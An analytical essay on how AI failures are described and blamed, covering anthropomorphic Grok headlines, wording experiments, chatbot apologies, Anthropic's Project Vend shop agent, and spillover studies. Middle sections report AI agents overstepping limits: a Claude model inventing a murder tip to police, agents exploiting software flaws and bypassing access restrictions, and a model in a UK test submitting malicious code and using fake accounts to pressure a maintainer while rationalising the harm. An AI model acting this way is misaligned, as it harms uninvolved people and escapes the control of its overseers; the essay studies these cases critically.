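Anthropomorphic language describes a machine as thinking, feeling, intending or apologising. In The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, Molloy argues that headlines using it misinform readers and protect xAI. She says a reader who sees "Grok says" will assume that somebody at xAI has found the problem and is working on it, when the company had only sent an insult. She also says the chatbot "takes the fall" while Musk and his executives escape scrutiny. She would have led with xAI's refusal to engage, which was news in itself.

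Williams and Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, make a broader version of the second complaint. They argue that talking about chatbots as if they were sentient implies that they are responsible, which draws attention away from developers. They also see a commercial motive, since words like "agent" and "intelligent" make a product sound more capable. They advise writers to say that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs", not that it "changed its mind". EPIC has also published a model bill that would treat chatbots as products and make developers liable for harm the chatbots cause.

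Other critics worry less about blame than about language that exaggerates what chatbots can do. Freire and colleagues quote Kambhampati and others, who warn that describing a model's output as a deliberate thought process gives a "false sense of model capability". Stuff (2025) offers writers practical advice, such as asking whether an AI said to "decide" only recommends, and naming the people accountable for it.

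The complaint that the headlines misinform is convincing and doesn't depend on any psychological experiment. A company's admission that its safeguards failed is an important fact that regulators and lawyers could use. Reporting an admission that the company never made is an error, whether or not it changes any reader's opinion of xAI.

Critics tend to assume that such wording protects companies, but whether it does depends on how readers interpret it. A sentence can have the chatbot as its subject and still be clear about who is responsible, provided that the verb describes something the chatbot did and the company is named nearby. Molloy herself writes that "Grok complied" with a request and that it "called itself" MechaHitler, and Techdirt introduces the requested apology with "Grok wrote", yet both pieces still hold xAI responsible.

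### How common the wording is

For *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI that 15 outlets published between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 1,631 were mainly about language models. The researchers used software to find the 2,188 sentences in which a model was the grammatical subject, then coded them by hand for two kinds of framing. Agentic framing presents the model as an agent that acts, and mentalistic framing also credits it with mental capacities such as thinking.

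The study found agentic framing in 742 articles, or 45.5% of those about language models. About one in five of these, 144 articles (8.8% of all those about language models), also described the model in explicitly mental terms. The study found no cases of the press attributing feelings or experiences to a model. In the terms of mind perception research, these reporters attributed some agency to chatbots but no experience.

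The wording varied between outlets but not significantly between regions. The New York Times, The Straits Times and the news agency AFP used mental terms more than their share of the coverage would predict. According to a summary of *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, some articles used such language when repeating a company's marketing, some used it as familiar shorthand, and some used it to attack the technology, for example by calling chatbots "bullshitters", a word for a kind of person.

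These findings weaken the claim that the press habitually treats chatbots as people, since reporters seldom described them as minds. They also give critics some support, because reporters rarely warned readers against seeing chatbots that way. Only 6.19% of the sentences with a model as subject included a negation that denied it agency, such as a statement that it does not understand what it writes.

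Neither percentage measures exactly what Molloy complained about. A report that "Grok apologises" need not contain any word for thinking, so a count of mental terms might miss it. The agentic count is probably too broad, since it would presumably include harmless sentences in which ChatGPT writes a poem. The articles also predate both Grok incidents and mostly weren't about harm, while Molloy was complaining about coverage of scandals, where the pattern may be different. Of the articles about mental health crises that Chung and colleagues studied, about three-quarters mainly blamed the AI system's behaviour.

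Most human-like wording about chatbots comes from people other than journalists. For a master's thesis, *Tracing the Humanisation of AI*, de Haan (2025) compared 3.4 million tweets with 23,000 news articles from 2020 to 2024. Such wording about ChatGPT was markedly more common on Twitter, where people often made it the subject of verbs such as "know", "say" and "think" and tended to call it "he". Researchers also use human-like wording. Freire and colleagues cite an analysis by Ibrahim and Cheng that found a growing share of anthropomorphic sentences in the abstracts of computer science papers. A newspaper that changed its style guide would therefore change a small part of the human-like wording its readers see.

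*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) examines whom newspapers hold responsible for creating and solving ethical problems with generative AI. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal attributed responsibility to society more often than to individuals. In research on news framing, the societal level usually covers institutions such as governments and industries. The result suggests that these newspapers do not present AI's problems mainly as the fault of careless users. It does not show that they scrutinize individual companies, because a newspaper can call for better industry rules without asking what xAI tested before it released a feature.

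### An experiment on the wording itself

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether human-like wording changes what readers think of AI. Between January and May 2026, they used an online platform to recruit people in the United States whose main language was English. After they excluded those who failed a reading test, 815 participants remained.

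Each participant answered questions about AI, read a packet of seven or eight pages, and then answered more questions. The packets contained extracts from three published articles, mostly neutral explanations of how a technology works. Some were about large language models and others about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy or watch. The researchers made two versions of each packet, one describing the technology in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. In the human-like version of one article, nobody understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

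The plain text about recommendation systems also described companies as using the systems to influence people, while the human-like version described the systems themselves as "strongly influencing" what people buy on Amazon and watch on YouTube. Making companies the actors is close to the change that Molloy and EPIC recommend.

The questions about responsibility described both small and serious harms. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find it closed. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. Other questions covered losing control of AI, AI replacing doctors and teachers, safety testing, and AI's overall effect on society, for 13 measures in all.

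The researchers estimated the effect of the wording by comparing how much each group's answers changed. Suppose the AI's average rank moved from 2.7 to 2.5 among people who read the human-like text and from 2.7 to 2.6 among those who read the plain text. Both groups would have held the AI slightly more responsible after reading, and the wording would account for 0.1 of a rank.

Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 3 in favour of no effect means the results are three times as likely if the wording makes no meaningful difference as if it does. By a common convention, 3 is moderate evidence and 10 is strong, while a value near 1 favours neither hypothesis. Bayes factors suit a study that might find no effect because, unlike an ordinary significance test, they can distinguish evidence of no effect from a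 lack of evidence.

With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The table shows the results for responsibility. The last column is for a separate group of 97 people, who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

| Party's responsibility | Language model texts | Recommendation system texts | Both combined | Catastrophe articles |
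|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | No effect | No change |
| Developer or deployer | No effect | No effect | No effect | No change |
| AI system | Inconclusive | No effect | No effect | Inconclusive |

The wording did not change the rank of the developer or deployer for either technology. If human-like language made readers excuse companies, that rank should have changed. For language models alone, the results leave open whether the wording changed how much responsibility readers assigned to the AI or the user.

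Only one comparison suggested an effect, and the evidence was weak. It concerned whether people who had read about language models expected AI to become as good as human teachers. The result fits the worry about exaggerated ability, but with 13 measures and two technologies, one weak result would not be surprising even if there were no effect.

The experiment also tested whether people pick up the language they read. Participants described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and an AI judge counted the human-like phrases. For language models, the experiment found strong evidence that the packet's wording made no difference (a Bayes factor of 18). The catastrophe articles, however, seemed to increase the number of human-like phrases. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.67, would normally count as weak and may be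 a misprint.

### How far the experiment answers the critics

Hou and colleagues included the group that read about catastrophes to check that a single reading could change opinions at all. Afterwards, these participants took a much darker view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor above 147,000). They also had less confidence in safety testing, though this may be partly because the two surveys asked different questions about it. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's substance probably matters more than its style.

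The check is less helpful for responsibility. Even reading several pages about AI rivalling nuclear weapons did not change how people ranked the developer or the user. These opinions may be firm, or the ranking may be too crude to register a change. Someone who blamed xAI at 90 out of 100 and Grok at 20, and later moved to 60 and 50, would still rank xAI above Grok. A ranking also has the same weakness as dividing 100 points, so separate ratings for each party would have been a better test.

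The reading test excluded 38 of the 200 people who read the plain text about language models and 25 of the 200 who read the human-like one. Chance could explain the difference. But if plain wording is harder to follow, the people who remained in the two groups may have differed slightly, and the style that critics recommend would have a practical drawback.

A larger problem is that nobody in the experiment read a story like the one about Grok. The packets used human-like language to explain technology in general, and the questions about harm then described new cases, worded separately from the packets. Molloy's claim is about a specific report that presents the chatbot's supposed apology when the company has said nothing. Readers of that report may form false beliefs about what xAI has done, and the experiment did not test for this.

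Describing the AI within the story of the harm may have more effect. In Joo's second study, giving the AI an age and hobbies raised its fault rating but did not lower ratings of the company. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) similarly reports that the way a model is introduced changes how people see its mind. Hou and colleagues did not include mind perception among their 13 measures. Even if an introduction changes what people think a chatbot can do, it may not change what they think its maker owes.

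The evidence so far does not support the strong claim that human-like wording in itself shields companies. Hou and colleagues note that two earlier studies, by Inie and others and by Dorsch and Deroy, also found no overall effect of such language on judgments of AI products. But Hou and colleagues tested only a single session of about 40 minutes with online participants, and they caution that small effects could build up over years of reading. The evidence also gives no reason to keep writing "Grok apologises". The reply that human-like language is fairly rare and sometimes critical is a good argument against banning it, but it does not justify an untrue headline.

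Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same article about the images and varying only the headline and the attribution. Some would read that Grok had apologised, and others that xAI had not explained itself. Readers would then rate xAI, Grok and the users separately, and say whether xAI had admitted fault. Answers to the last question might well differ most between the two groups.

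### What people want from a chatbot's apology

Chatbots routinely apologise for ordinary mistakes, and users often like it. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people judged a chatbot's apologies for three errors. The chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving, cited an article that did not exist, or got the time zone of a restaurant booking wrong. Participants saw two apologies at a time, each followed by the same correction, and chose the better one.

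The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added a cause, for example that the chatbot had not accounted for the time zone. The empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and mentioned the harm, such as the confusion and inconvenience of a mixed-up booking.

Overall, participants liked the explanatory apology most, then the empathetic one, then the rote one, but the order depended on the mistake. They clearly preferred the explanation for the booking. For the biased career advice, they preferred empathy, and the explanation did no better than a bare "I'm sorry". For the invented citation, they didn't reliably prefer any apology over another after correction for multiple comparisons.

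About half of the people who chose the explanation did so because they wanted to know what had gone wrong. Only 8% mentioned accountability. Among those who rejected an explanation, 12% thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem with the biased advice, where the chatbot attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data. That was probably true, but some participants took it as avoiding responsibility.

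Few participants thought the chatbot could be responsible. On average, they rated chatbots' control over their actions and responsibility for them at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. In their comments, 39% described chatbots as mere code, and 31% pointed to the people who make or use them. One wrote, "The humans behind the AI are responsible." People can evidently appreciate an apology from something they do not hold responsible, perhaps because the apology is polite or helps them avoid the same error next time.

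People who saw less agency in chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that warm words make up for the perceived lack of a mind. The association was fairly weak, and people who enjoyed chatting casually with chatbots also favoured empathy, so wanting a pleasant manner may have little to do with beliefs about minds.

The study does not show that an apology restores trust. Participants said they would trust the chatbot more after the booking error than after the biased advice or the false citation, but the question was about the mistake, not the apology. The errors were hypothetical and minor, and the chatbot always corrected them at once. Someone whose photograph Grok altered would have much more to forgive, and no correction could fully undo the harm.

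For serious wrongs, Ashktorab and colleagues refer to the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, which has twelve features, including an accurate record of what happened, acceptance of blame by someone with the standing to accept it, and a commitment to reform. xAI's July 2025 statement had several of these. The company described the failure, apologised to the people who had seen the posts, and listed what it had changed. Some readers might see its emphasis on outdated code as an excuse, like the chatbot's remark about its training data.

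The letter of apology that Grok generated in January described the wrong and expressed regret, but Grok could not investigate xAI's safeguards or promise to change them, and the next user could get a defiant version by asking for one. A chatbot that has misread a time zone can apologise and correct the booking in the same reply, but when the failure lies in what the company allowed the chatbot to do, only the company can correct it. A more useful reply from Grok would have directed users to a statement by someone at xAI.

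## Gullible shopkeepers and a false police tip, or AI agents judged as workers

Grok's failures were in the text and images it produced. An AI agent is a model that also uses tools to carry out a task, such as ordering stock or filling in a web form, with little human supervision. When an agent fails, commentators often judge it as they would an employee, asking whether it was foolish or dishonest, and sometimes who gave it the job.

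### Claudius and the tungsten cubes

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The instructions for the model, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 named Claudius, were to make a profit and keep its balance from falling below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers through Slack, the office messaging system. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler, though nobody told the model that the two were the same company.

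The customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it gave in easily on prices. It gave discount codes to people who asked, and others then used those discounts to argue their own prices down. It also gave some things away, including a tungsten cube, a block of very dense metal that had become an office craze. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

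Trickery doesn't explain all of the shop's losses. For a while Claudius told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. The steepest fall in the shop's value came when it bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Anthropic's original account attributes this to Claudius quoting prices without doing any research, whereas its December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes "mischievous" employees who "goaded" Claudius into selling at a loss. The later account makes Claudius look gullible rather than careless, so the employees look responsible too.

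Anthropic's own guess at the cause was that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. If so, the problem traces back to Anthropic, which did the training.

### A manager and a checklist

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools. It could always see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also required it to check the price and delivery time before replying to a customer who asked for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

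Giving Claudius a boss, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, was less successful. Cash was supposed to stop the indiscriminate generosity, and discounts did fall by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item rather than part of it, as a discount does. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Cash, and points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model. A business that wants one agent to supervise another should probably choose a supervisor with different weaknesses.

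Employees talked the agents into other things as well. One persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted on a name for the new chief executive, and Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected to the post. Both agents were also ready to agree to a contract that American law forbids, until another employee stepped in.

It is hard to tell what produced the better results, since the models, tools and instructions all changed. Anthropic also admits that its staff, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so fewer requests may explain some of the fall in discounts.

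Partly for that reason, Anthropic handed control of Claudius to reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who tested the set-ups from both phases and also found ways to get things for free. This was a tougher test because Anthropic did not control the setting. But journalists invited to find weaknesses in a shop are not typical customers either, and neither trial shows how often ordinary shoppers would try to get free goods. A company that opened Claudius to the public also might not be able to dismiss the chatbot's promises as jokes, since Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's wrong answer.

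### Whom people laughed at

Most of the jokes mocked the model, and Anthropic made many of them. It wrote up the first phase as a performance review and concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic let Claude run a shop* (2025) joked that Claude would not be up for promotion any time soon. Willison's *Project Vend* was ironic about the experiment instead, calling it "what could possibly go wrong?" news. The pranksters got the most favourable treatment, with Anthropic describing them as having fun while helping to find flaws that might cause real problems elsewhere.

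The good humour is understandable because no outsider was hurt. Anthropic had trained the model, put it to work and supplied the money, and its own staff tricked it. Few people would find it funny if an agent were tricked into giving away a pensioner's savings.

Gullibility is not obviously a moral failing. Unlike a callous person, who disregards other people's interests, a gullible person believes too readily, and people usually blame whoever took advantage. But a cashier who gives away the shop's money to anyone with a good story has let the owner down. Under the Path Model of Blame, the agent's blame depends on whether it had an obligation to be more careful and the capacity to do so. Claudius's instructions to make a profit gave it something like that obligation. But it went back to giving discounts within days of renouncing them, which suggests that it lacked the capacity. That would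 shift the blame to the people who had put it in charge.

The experiments on AI and blame are little help here. Studies by Joo and by Carro and Lagnado measured fault for things like mislabelled photos and a bank hack, where nobody had fooled the AI. This leaves no direct evidence on whether people who think an agent is gullible blame the trickster more, blame the company more, or only conclude that the agent is bad at its job. A vignette experiment could keep the loss the same and vary whether the agent gave away the money in response to a lie, a polite request or nothing at all. Participants would rate the agent, the customer, the developer and the deployer separately, and rate the agent's character apart from its competence.

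### A false tip about a murder

Claudius mostly cost its own maker money, but another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, sent the police a false tip. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia Police Department website that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote that it "may have information" and made up a sighting of someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The police system flagged the tip as spam, for reasons the department did not explain, and homicide investigators never received it.

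Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October. Haiku had been inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It had been told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this kind of error alongside others, such as exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

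The explanation about the instructions is partly an admission, because Anthropic wrote them and chose to run the model on real websites. It also excuses the model by making it look like a temp who followed the list too literally. But nobody would need to tell a human temp not to send the police an invented sighting in a murder case, and a false tip is arguably destructive anyway. Both the model's judgment and the company's precautions seem to have failed. The small impact was mostly luck, since a more convincing tip might have wasted a detective's time or implicated an innocent person.

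The police directed their complaint at the company. In a statement, they referred to "real victims, grieving families", told Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, and called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was actually longer. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Haiku sent it, and told the police nine days later. The nine days are easier to defend, since a company might need time to check what had happened and look for similar cases. The 72 days are more worrying because they suggest that nobody at Anthropic knew during that time what its model had told the police. Police officials later met company representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

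### How the headlines described it

Headlines from six outlets presented the AI as the source of the tip, and five also named Anthropic. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* attributes the accusation to the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, continues with the police's words about victims and families. These headlines are better than "Grok apologises" because they report an event that took place, and most of them tell the reader which company to ask about it.

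Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, was less careful. The article's summary says the police accused the model of sending the tip and adds that it "didn't inform them for months". Informing the police was Anthropic's job, and the police had blamed the company for not doing it, but the summary blames the model instead. The sentence was probably written in a hurry, but it shows how easily a company's failing can be attributed to its product.

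Viviani (2026), in *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, wrote that the model "posed as someone with information". "Posed" suggests an intention to deceive, which nobody has established. But it is a fair enough description of the message, since the text was in the first person and any reader would have assumed that a witness wrote it.

Coverage of the wider disclosure varied more. Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026) makes the agents sound like burglars. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) keeps the company's word, "unintended". Calling the actions unintended means only that Anthropic did not mean them to happen. It does not address the police's complaint that the company should have prevented the false tip and reported it sooner.

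### The UK test

In a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026, another Claude model, Claude Mythos 5, was supposed to be solving a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs and acknowledges that they affected real people and organisations.

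### Merciless, deceptive or deceived

Journalists described the attack in moral terms, as in the Tech Times UK headline *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). An earlier report by Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, had a headline about "rogue" agents and "a heap of deception".

Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presented Claude as almost a victim: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." In the similar incidents it covered, tests built by an outside partner had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet.

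The right word depends on what the model believed was real. If Mythos 5 believed that its targets were part of the exercise, it was gullible and the test's designers deserve more of the blame, since nobody owes mercy to a simulated person. If it had worked out that they were real and carried on, "no mercy" fits better. "Deception" fits the fake accounts, and perhaps also a model that convinces itself of whatever lets it finish the task.

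The evidence suggests that Mythos 5 was not simply gullible. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the UK incident in simulated copies of the test. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models. When Anthropic studied the earlier incidents, it edited the record to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

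In at least one case, a direct order worked better than a hint. Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes a model that stopped only when researchers clearly told it that it had no authorisation. This is more useful to anyone deploying an agent than knowing whether to call it merciless, but one example is weak evidence that orders will work reliably.

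### Why a developer might call its own model reckless

Anthropic's descriptions of the incidents became harsher over the summer. In July, according to The Decoder, the company classed the first incidents it found as infrastructure and operational errors rather than alignment failures, because the models had reasonably assumed that the systems they attacked were simulated. By September it was calling the models' actions "misaligned". Security Affairs reports that the company had also adopted the labels "biased reasoning", for interpreting evidence selectively to keep working, and "recklessness", for a willingness to cause harm in single-minded pursuit of a task.

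One can read this as growing candour. The July account blamed a badly configured test, which is embarrassing but easy to fix, and barely criticised the company's main product. The later accounts criticise the product itself. They also warn customers about what to expect, since better information might be enough for an agent that was merely deceived, but a reckless one needs firm limits on what it can access. Anthropic also supported its moral criticism with a measurement, which makes it hard to dismiss as public relations. When it tested newer models on copies of the same scenarios, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to between 31% and 33%, according to Security Affairs.

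The less flattering reading is that moral words put some distance between the company and the harm. A carmaker would not call its brakes reckless, and when Anthropic calls Claude reckless, it can seem more like an investigator of someone else's conduct than the manufacturer of a faulty product. Its list of errors refers to Claude submitting a form "when it should not have", which places the duty on Claude. The September assessment also includes something like a character reference, noting that the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide the evidence.

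The wording alone doesn't show which reading is right. A better test is whether the company also describes its own part in what happened. Anthropic did this reasonably well with the false tip by quoting the gap in its instructions. A statement that called Haiku a liar without mentioning the instructions would have deserved suspicion.

The experiments on human-like wording and on the bank robbery suggest that Anthropic does little to protect itself from blame by calling its model reckless. But the participants read neutral explanations or invented stories, not a company's criticism of its own product. Such criticism might earn the company extra credit for honesty, or it might sound like an attempt to shift blame.

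A company can draw criticism by disclosing its model's faults. In May 2025, VentureBeat reported a "major backlash" among developers after Anthropic revealed that Claude Opus 4 might, in some circumstances and with enough access to a user's computer, report wrongdoing to the authorities. VentureBeat nicknamed this the "ratting" mode and at first called it a feature, then corrected itself because nobody had designed the model to do it. People had mistaken a fault that Anthropic disclosed for a deliberate choice. A commentator at the technology publisher O'Reilly strongly commended Anthropic's openness and guessed that most other AI companies would have preferred to keep quiet. If companies get bad headlines for finding and publishing faults, their competitors have a reason to search less thoroughly for their own.

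### What Anthropic and governments did next

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company announced this along with the disclosure, so headlines about the disclosure can't have caused it. But Anthropic had already informed the police and the White House, and could easily guess how people would react to the news. The measure doesn't improve Claude's judgment, but it prevents Claude from sending a false tip through a police website during these tests. It may also make the tests worse at predicting how an agent will behave once customers connect it to the real web.

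AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as it normally did at the time when testing hacking ability. It no longer does this by default, and it has tightened its security and monitoring. It now argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This makes the people running the test responsible for preventing harm, however others judge the model's character.

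Governments and campaigners also directed their responses at companies. IANS reports that Anthropic's disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. ABC News reports that in September, before the disclosure, Donald Trump gathered technology leaders to sign an agreement to police themselves, which he called "morally binding". Such a promise gives a city police department little to enforce. ABC News also mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI over an incident in which its agents allegedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a security test.

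### Whether employers will hesitate

Stories like these might put employers off using AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues mention the outrage over Grok's extremist posts and write that such moral risks add to organisations' hesitation to use AI for sensitive tasks. They cite another author's work for this claim. Their own four studies measured how people divide responsibility when a human and an AI work as a team, not whether organisations hesitate.

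In the first study, 302 people imagined working in a bank's lending team that had discriminated against loan applicants. Some had an AI teammate and others a human one, and nothing in the story showed which team member had caused the problem. On average, participants rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. The other three studies, with about 1,500 people in total, found gaps of 9 to 14 points.

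In the fourth study, working with an AI raised the responsibility assigned to the human by about the same amount whether participants were judging themselves or another employee. Participants still showed the usual bias in their own favour and were eight to ten points easier on themselves than on the other employee.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. People saw the AI as working within limits set by others, so they saw the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. How much of a mind people saw in the AI did not explain the result. This fits the finding that people blame an AI more when it chooses a crime for itself, because the lending AI had no such freedom. It is harder to reconcile with Dong and Bocian's studies, in which people judged their own selfish choice less harshly if an AI had approved it. An AI's approval may give people an excuse that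 an AI teammate does not.

The studies were not preregistered, and all four were about bank loans. They also offer little evidence about an agent like Claudius, which had no human colleague sharing its decisions. But they do give employees a reason to be wary, because a loan officer who works with an AI may take more of the blame for a mistake than one who works with a colleague, even if nobody knows who made it. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here some of the people blamed themselves.

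Employers might draw a different lesson, since a human teammate gives the public someone to blame other than the machine the company bought. To find out whether moral judgments about AI affect what employers buy, researchers would need to study managers. They could show managers the same failure rate and losses, describe the agent as gullible, dishonest or merely inaccurate, and see which one they would still put to work. Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius and then opened two more branches of the shop, but it is only one employer, and an unusual one.

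## How one system's bad act affects trust in others and support for regulation

An employer who reads that one company's AI sent the police a false tip may hesitate to buy another company's AI. This is an example of moral spillover, in which a judgment about one AI system spreads to others, and it means a company can lose customers over a rival's mistake. Anger at a single chatbot might also lead people to support rules that cover all chatbots, though there is much less evidence for that.

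### An assistant that sabotages the office

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two preregistered vignette experiments about an office assistant who does calculations, looks things up and writes summaries. In the harmful version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto the company's equipment on the day of an important deadline, planning to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Colleagues can't do their work, and many are scolded. In the harmless version, the assistant downloads specialised software by the usual procedure and the day passes normally.

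In the first study, 720 Americans read about an unnamed chatbot or human personal assistant. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to behave badly, for example by disobeying orders and breaking the law, and how likely it was to behave well, for example by taking a risk to save someone in danger. They also rated how much it deserved moral concern, such as respectful treatment. Then they answered the same questions about chatbot or human assistants in general.

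The second study, with 684 participants, called the assistant Ezal, a name that people in a pilot study had found neither very human nor very machine-like. It described Ezal as either "a human assistant" or "a smart artificial assistant". This time everyone rated both AIs in general and humans in general. The table gives the average ratings for bad behaviour.

| Who participants rated | After the harmless download | After the sabotage | Rise |
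|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: the chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Study 1: chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Study 1: the human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| Study 1: human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Study 2: Ezal the AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| Study 2: AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Study 2: Ezal the human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| Study 2: humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

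In the first study, one chatbot's sabotage made participants think worse of chatbots in general, and one human personal assistant's sabotage did the same for personal assistants. These two effects did not differ significantly. In the second study, participants thought worse of AIs in general when the wrongdoer was an AI named Ezal, but did not think worse of humans in general when Ezal was a human. The averages and standard errors imply a Cohen's d of roughly 0.9 for chatbots and 0.7 for human assistants in the first study, and 0.8 for AIs and 0.1 for humans in the second. The first three effects are medium to large, even though the story was about a stranger's office.

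The other ratings changed less. After the sabotage, participants expected worse behaviour from both chatbots and human assistants. Their ratings of how much moral concern each group deserved fell by a little under 0.4 points. In the second study, concern for AIs in general fell from 4.28 to 3.65, while concern for humans did not change significantly.

Participants judged Ezal less harshly as an AI than as a human, even though the AI's conduct made them think worse of other AIs. According to the article's text, participants in the first study judged the unnamed chatbot more harshly than the human assistant, but the article's averages show the reverse. People in both studies therefore seem to have been more lenient towards the individual machine than towards the individual person.

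The "double standard" in the title refers to how much opinions changed. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants expected less bad behaviour from AIs in general (3.61) than from humans in general (4.15). They already thought that humans behaved badly fairly often, and they had met thousands of people, so reading about another dishonest office worker gave them no new information. Most people know far fewer AI systems, and they may be right to learn more from a single case when they have little other evidence. The difference therefore isn't necessarily a prejudice against machines.

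Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are all much alike, but their experiments did not test this. The assistant's name, the size of the group and the request to rate both groups also changed between the two studies, and any of these changes could explain why the spillover to humans disappeared. Each analysis lost between a sixth and a fifth of the people recruited, many because they had misread the story. Some, for example, took the AI for a human, which was an easy mistake because few real chatbots would sabotage a computer to avoid work.

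### Failures of government algorithms

Research on government had already found something similar. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong, and the second group rated a person in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a fairly small effect (d = 0.36). The effect was about the same size in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

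Longoni and colleagues tested the explanation that people think algorithms are all alike. In one version of a later study, a note explained that different states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. The expected chance of error for another state's algorithm dropped from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer significantly higher than the rating for a person. This supports the explanation, because participants who just disliked algorithms would have kept expecting errors. The effect also disappeared when the second state's algorithm only made a first calculation and a person made the final decision.

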